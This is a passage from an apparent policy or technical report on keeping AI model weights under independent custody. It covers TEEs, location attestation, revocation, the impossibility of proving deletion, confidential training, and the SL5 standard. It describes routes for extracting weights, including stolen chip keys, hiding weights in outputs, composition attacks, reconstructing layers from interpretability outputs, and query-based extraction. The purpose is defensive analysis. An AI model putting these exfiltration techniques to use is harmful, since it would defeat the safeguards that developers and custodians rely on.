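The server that runs the model is harder to protect this way. It uses one maker's CPUs and usually one maker's GPUs, and by the time it starts work, the complete weight key is in its memory. Requiring both chips' signatures helps less than it appears to, as TEE.fail showed. A developer could instead encrypt the first half of the model's layers under a key released only to Intel machines and the second half under a key released only to AMD machines. An attacker who broke one company's technology would then get only half the weights. However, the two groups of servers would have to exchange intermediate results for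 every word, and both would probably use NVIDIA GPUs, so both would still depend on NVIDIA.

### Proving where a machine stands

A physical attack requires access to the machine. If a release policy accepts any genuine chip of the right model, attackers can use a machine of their own, such as a second-hand server in a garage. Custodians can limit attackers' options by accepting only chips known to be in a guarded building.

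AMD and Intel each provide a way to show who a server belongs to. A cloud provider registered with AMD can install a signing key called the VLEK, which AMD derives from a seed it manages for that provider, so a report signed with the key shows which cloud the machine belongs to. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a certificate that contains the machine's identifier. Each method works only with its maker's processors. The chip's ordinary signing key protects the VLEK on its way to the chip, so on Milan processors the VLEK may be no safer than the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted.

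Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* works with processors from different makers. The organisation that manages the servers records each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the maker's evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker steals the key of a machine elsewhere, the maker's certificate ties that key to a different chip, so the comparison fails. In tests, this added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel servers. Sakurai tested Arm's version in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

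Another design, Data Center Execution Assurance, links the attestation to a TPM, a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai objects that getting a signed statement from the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and that the TPM is one more thing to attack. The delay would hardly matter for a server that loads a model once a week, but the second objection is reasonable.

These proofs depend on someone controlling access to the building that houses the hardware. *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines and leaves physical security and purchasing to the organisation. If the developer owns the data centre, its signed list of chips gives no protection against the developer. Custodians would have to insist on a host with no stake in the weights, and then trust it not to open its own servers.

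Location certificates don't protect against a dishonest chip maker either. *TEE Anchor* checks the chip's identifier against a list but doesn't check the signing key, so a maker could sign a false report in the name of a listed chip. Sakurai considered certifying the signing keys instead, but they change with every security update, so the list would be laborious to maintain. Custodians guarding a few hundred servers might accept that work, but it would do little to protect them from a maker that knows the private keys.

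### Revocation and inspection

If somebody extracts a chip's key, the maker can revoke the certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject the key. But the maker first has to learn of the theft, and Sakurai notes that the maker may take time to act on a report. He therefore lets the organisation withdraw its own endorsement of a machine without waiting for the maker. Custodians could go further and each keep a list of banned chips.

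Revocation suits a service that has new data to protect every day. Like public logging, it comes too late for weights that have already been copied. It doesn't require control of the building, but someone has to notice that a key was extracted, and a developer that extracted one from its own server would have no reason to report it.

Inspectors chosen by the custodians could check for tampering directly by watching the installation of each server, sealing it and returning without notice. If someone has tampered with one server among 1,000 and inspectors open 50 at random each month, they have a 5 percent chance of finding it on each visit and about a 46 percent chance over a year. These figures assume that the tampering device stays in place, but an attacker who needed it only long enough to take one key could remove it before the next visit.

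Custodians could therefore watch the servers continuously. They could put the servers in a locked cage that opens only with keys from both the host and the custodians, with cameras that send pictures abroad. The cage could also contain sensors that cut the power when someone opens it, much as an HSM erases its keys when it detects tampering. A cage around a whole cluster would be expensive and would slow routine repairs, since parts fail often. The custodians would also need to trust the people who installed the sensors.

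Custodians can spread their key shares across five countries, but the servers are in one, and that country's police can enter the building, remove the inspectors and turn off the cameras while the weights are still in the servers' memory.

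## Readable copies outside the scheme

A locked server cage, honest custodians and sound chips protect only copies of the weights encrypted under the custodians' key. By the time a developer encrypts the weights this way, they have usually existed in readable form for months, and the custodians cannot control those earlier copies.

### Copies made before the key

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months. Machines fail during that time, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and whatever else the program needs to resume. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. A program that saved a checkpoint every three hours would write 720 of them in a 90-day run. Developers delete many checkpoints but keep some to compare versions or recover from a mistake,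 and storage systems make their own replicas and backups.

Anyone who can read a late checkpoint, a fine-tuned version or a quantised version of a model has most of what the custodians are guarding. A checkpoint from the last week of a training run is nearly the finished model. A fine-tuned version differs only slightly from the model it started from, and a quantised version contains the same weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory.

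Suppose a developer finishes a model and five independent custodians create a wrapping key for it. An approved program encrypts the files under a weight key that the developer never sees. If an engineer's server still holds a recent unencrypted checkpoint, the developer can read those weights without the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention insecure backups as one way to defeat a confidential inference system, but their design doesn't cover the rest of a model's life cycle. They outline two ways for owners to give up their own access to the weights. The owner can harden the ordinary servers used for training and destroy the readable weights after encrypting them, or it can train inside a TEE so that readable weights never leave it. They call the first option "best-effort", and outsiders have no good way to check that the readable weights were destroyed.

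### Why nobody can prove a deletion

A developer can easily prove that it has a file. A custodian who also has the file sends a random number, the developer hashes the number together with the file, and the custodian compares the result with its own hash. No equivalent test shows that the developer lacks a file, because a developer with a hidden copy can give any answer that an honest one could.

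The closest method is a proof of secure erasure, which Perito and Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small embedded devices. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, and the device must return a keyed hash of all of it. A device that has kept its old contents has no room for the new data and gives the wrong answer. This works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and can stop it getting help from another machine. Neither condition holds for a data centre, and its owner could have copied two terabytes of weights to a pocket-sized drive beforehand.

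Quantum cryptography offers certified deletion, in which the holder of a ciphertext can prove that it has given up the ability to decrypt it. This requires the sender to encode the ciphertext in quantum states, which nobody can copy, so it doesn't work for a checkpoint stored on a disk as ordinary data.

That leaves ordinary evidence, such as storage logs, sworn statements and drives shredded in front of witnesses. These help against carelessness. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists unwiped discarded storage devices among the easy, low-risk openings for an attacker. But shredding a drive proves only that one drive is gone. Other copies of the file may exist, and no device counts them, whereas witnesses could count Apple's administrative cards as the HSM issued them.

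### A small worked case

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to test a model for safety without showing its weights to the auditor. (It is unrelated to the similarly named proposal for certifying proprietary software.) An optional first stage, called PREPARE, makes a quantised version of the model inside a TEE:

1. The TEE boots an approved image, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
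2. The developer checks the attestation and uses the public key to create a symmetric key, k, along with an encrypted copy of k that only the TEE can open.
3. The developer encrypts the model under k and sends it to the TEE with the encrypted copy of k.
4. The TEE recovers k, decrypts the model, quantises it, and computes a hash of each version.
5. The TEE encrypts the quantised model under k and returns it to the developer. It also publishes an attestation that ties the two hashes together.

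This suits its purpose, which is to hide the weights from the machine's host and the auditor while proving that the small model came from the large one. It hides nothing from the developer, who starts with the readable model, creates k, and can decrypt the result. The TEE generates only the key pair.

A few changes would turn PREPARE into a custody step. The model would arrive encrypted, with its weight key wrapped under the custodians' public key, Y. The TEE would attest to the custodians and unwrap the weight key with their partial results. After quantising the model, it would encrypt the small version under a new weight key, wrap that key under Y, and erase the readable copies. The final attestation could stay as it is. The developer would then receive files it couldn't open without the custodians, as long as nobody had a readable copy of the original.

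The Schnabl team's prototype ran its audits on an eight-billion-parameter model in Amazon enclaves without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or word-fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without a TEE. That speed may be tolerable for a short test, but training needs far more computation.

### Sealing from the first checkpoint

To seal a model from the start, the custodians would have to generate their wrapping key before the developer saved any valuable checkpoint. The initial random weights are worthless, but a developer that kept a readable checkpoint from halfway through a run could produce its own copy of the model with half the computation. Generating the key before training begins avoids an argument over when the model became valuable.

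The training program would run in TEEs on every server. It would encrypt each checkpoint under a weight key created inside the TEEs and wrap that key under Y. The approved image would have to contain Y, because the developer could substitute its own public key if the program read Y from a configuration file. After a crash, the restarted servers would attest to the custodians and request partial results. At the rate Meta reported, this would happen nearly nine times a day. If too many custodians were offline, thousands of GPUs would sit idle.

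According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels require the TEE to generate and store the weight-encryption key itself. They note that this is awkward because some virtual-machine TEEs have no persistent storage, so a key held only in memory is lost when the machine stops. Wrapping the key under Y solves this, since the TEE can discard the key and request it again.

Outsiders would also need evidence about every job that handled the weights. Each job could publish an attestation like PREPARE's, which ties the measurement of the program to hashes of its input and output. An auditor would work backwards from the released model to the fine-tuned version, the pretrained version and the random initial weights. If every program in the chain writes weights only in encrypted form under Y, those jobs left no readable copy outside a TEE. If one fine-tuning job ran on an ordinary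 server, the auditor has to assume the developer kept its input and output.

Many new models are made by training an older one further, so the older model would be part of the chain too. If a developer keeps a readable base model in ordinary storage, the developer can't completely seal the models trained from it, although the base model may lack the improvements made since.

### What confidential training can do in 2026

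Training is harder to protect than inference because the processors must combine the adjustments each has computed after every step. In January 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* reported that TEEs made each step 8.68 times longer on average on four GPUs. For GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, the step took 41.6 times longer. Every message leaving a chip had to be encrypted and authenticated, and the number of messages grew with the number of GPUs. Sending larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to about threefold.

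Newer hardware has changed this for a single server. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight Blackwell GPUs, using models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters. With a lower-precision number format, steps took 24 percent longer than in a normal run. So a developer could probably fine-tune a mid-sized model confidentially in 2026 at a reasonable cost.

Frontier training runs across thousands of servers, and GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode blocks this on the hardware they tested, so data has to pass through both servers' CPUs over the encrypted channel, which carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A 400-gigabit network card, which is common in such servers, can carry 50 gigabytes per second. They didn't measure the effect on training, which would depend on how much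 of each step the servers spend communicating.

NVIDIA's next generation has a larger protected unit. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as one TEE with encrypted links between all the chips. It is intended for training as well as inference. The rack supports a new standard for connecting devices directly to a TEE, which Asad and Grunseid expect to remove the detour through the CPUs if both the GPU and the network card support it. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production and claims "near-native performance". A run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 such racks, all attested and connected by encrypted links.

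Some developers also train on other chips. The blogger elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips alongside NVIDIA's, and that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. The second claim may be out of date or too broad, since in November 2025 Google announced a private AI service that runs on TPUs in protected enclaves. A developer that moves a run between chip types needs every one of them to protect the weights, because a single unprotected cluster would produce readable checkpoints.

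### Ordinary work that lets weights out

People still need to work on the model after it is sealed. Each kind of work requires a program that can read the weights, and that program has to return some output.

| Work | What has to come out | How the weights could come out with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Text | Hidden in the answers, slowly |
| Fine-tuning | A new set of weights | Encrypted to the wrong key, or not encrypted |
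| Evaluation | Scores and transcripts | Hidden in large log files |
| Interpretability research | Internal values of the model | Reconstructed from the values themselves |

Fine-tuning is the easiest to exploit because its legitimate output is a complete set of weights. If the custodians approve a fine-tuning program that lets the user choose the output key, the developer can run it with a trivial change to the model and read the result. PREPARE would allow the same thing if someone used it unmodified, because it returns the model encrypted under the developer's key.

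Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is harder to police because the researchers need detailed data. At its simplest, a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to get y = Wx. Suppose a tiny layer turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 3). Those two outputs are the columns of W, so anyone who sees them knows all the layer's weights. In general, if a layer takes n numbers as input, anyone with its outputs for n linearly independent inputs can compute W = YX⁻¹, where the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y the outputs, even though each request for an output could be a reasonable experiment.

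Users can also recover a little of a model's weights through ordinary paid queries. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models this way for less than $20. Schnabl and colleagues list this kind of extraction as a gap in their own protocol.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also raise the problem in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states. They warn that current accelerators have no way to stop "composition attacks", which get data out by combining individually authorised operations. One remedy they consider promising is to allow only fixed, pre-combined GPU programs that reviewers have verified can't leak data, alone or together. Another is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator protects its own memory without trusting the CPU and attests to the sequence of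 tasks it runs.

Their draft proposes a "Weight Enclave" for systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability. The enclave is an isolated part of an air-gapped network, within a single building, that runs only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth is meant to stop the weights leaving even if everything else fails. At one megabit per second, sending two terabytes of weights would take about six months, or about 46 days if they were first rounded to four bits. The same line could carry about 30,000 tokens of text per second, so the limit would interfere with little ordinary work.

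The limit is weaker when the weights are encrypted, because a 256-bit weight key crosses a one-megabit-per-second line in about a quarter of a millisecond. If the developer keeps the encrypted files in cheap storage outside the enclave, a leaked key is enough to recover the weights from them. The encrypted files would therefore also have to stay behind the limit, and the custodians, not the developer, would have to control the equipment that enforces it.

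Bandwidth limits do work against the matrix trick, because the exported values must contain at least as much information as the weights. They also make it harder to train across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit, and acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible when the sites are far apart.

Reviewing every research program would take 100 full-time staff if two reviewers at each of five custodians spent half a day on each of 100 experiments a week. It would be more practical to approve a few general services, such as one that fine-tunes a sealed model on a supplied dataset and one that returns a limited number of internal values. Researchers could then use these without a new approval each time, but they would have less freedom in the experiments they run. Debugging and disaster recovery also create pressure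 for exceptions, because memory dumps contain readable weights and a backup is most useful when it works without the custodians.

### Training the model again

A developer that has sealed every copy of a model still has its training data, its code and the staff who know how to use them, so it can train another model. The new weights will differ, but the new model may be about as capable, and no custodian will have any control over it.

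The *SL5 Standard* counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect because an adversary can use them for distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. The developer of a sealed model has many of these answers because it serves the model to users. It could also store the data and code under the custodians' key, but that would do little to contain the knowledge. A later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights notes that weights can be kept in one place, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

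Custody therefore imposes a cost and a delay on the developer. The first copy requires paying for a full training run, and a large run occupies a cluster for weeks and involves many employees, so it is harder to hide than copying a file. A government that wanted the weights immediately would have to wait for the run to finish. But the price falls over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that took 90 days would take about 11 days on the same hardware two years later.

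### What developers say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model and described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that held them. It called those limits preliminary and hoped to make them low enough that an intruder would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed. The security standard Anthropic was meeting was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

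OpenAI had described similar practices in 2024. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held its research weights, and its research network blocked outbound traffic except to approved destinations. It also called for accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until an attested GPU loaded them. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with RAND's levels, rising to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

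These controls restrict employees and intruders but not management, so a developer that follows all of them can still decrypt the weights on demand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss a model that its own developer can't access, but only as a design option. They don't say that Claude works this way.

RAND's five levels rank defences by the attacker they should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
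|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Thiergart and colleagues compare the last group to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level. The task force thanks the security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies for contributing to its draft, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse it. It also asks developers to approach chip makers now, because new hardware protections take years to develop.

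A developer could reach SL5 and still be able to read its own weights. The draft standard's dual authorisation rule requires two vetted people but lets both work for the developer. RAND's requirement that the key stay inside the TEE comes closer to preventing this, but it relies on audited and signed code, and the auditors and signers could all work for the developer.
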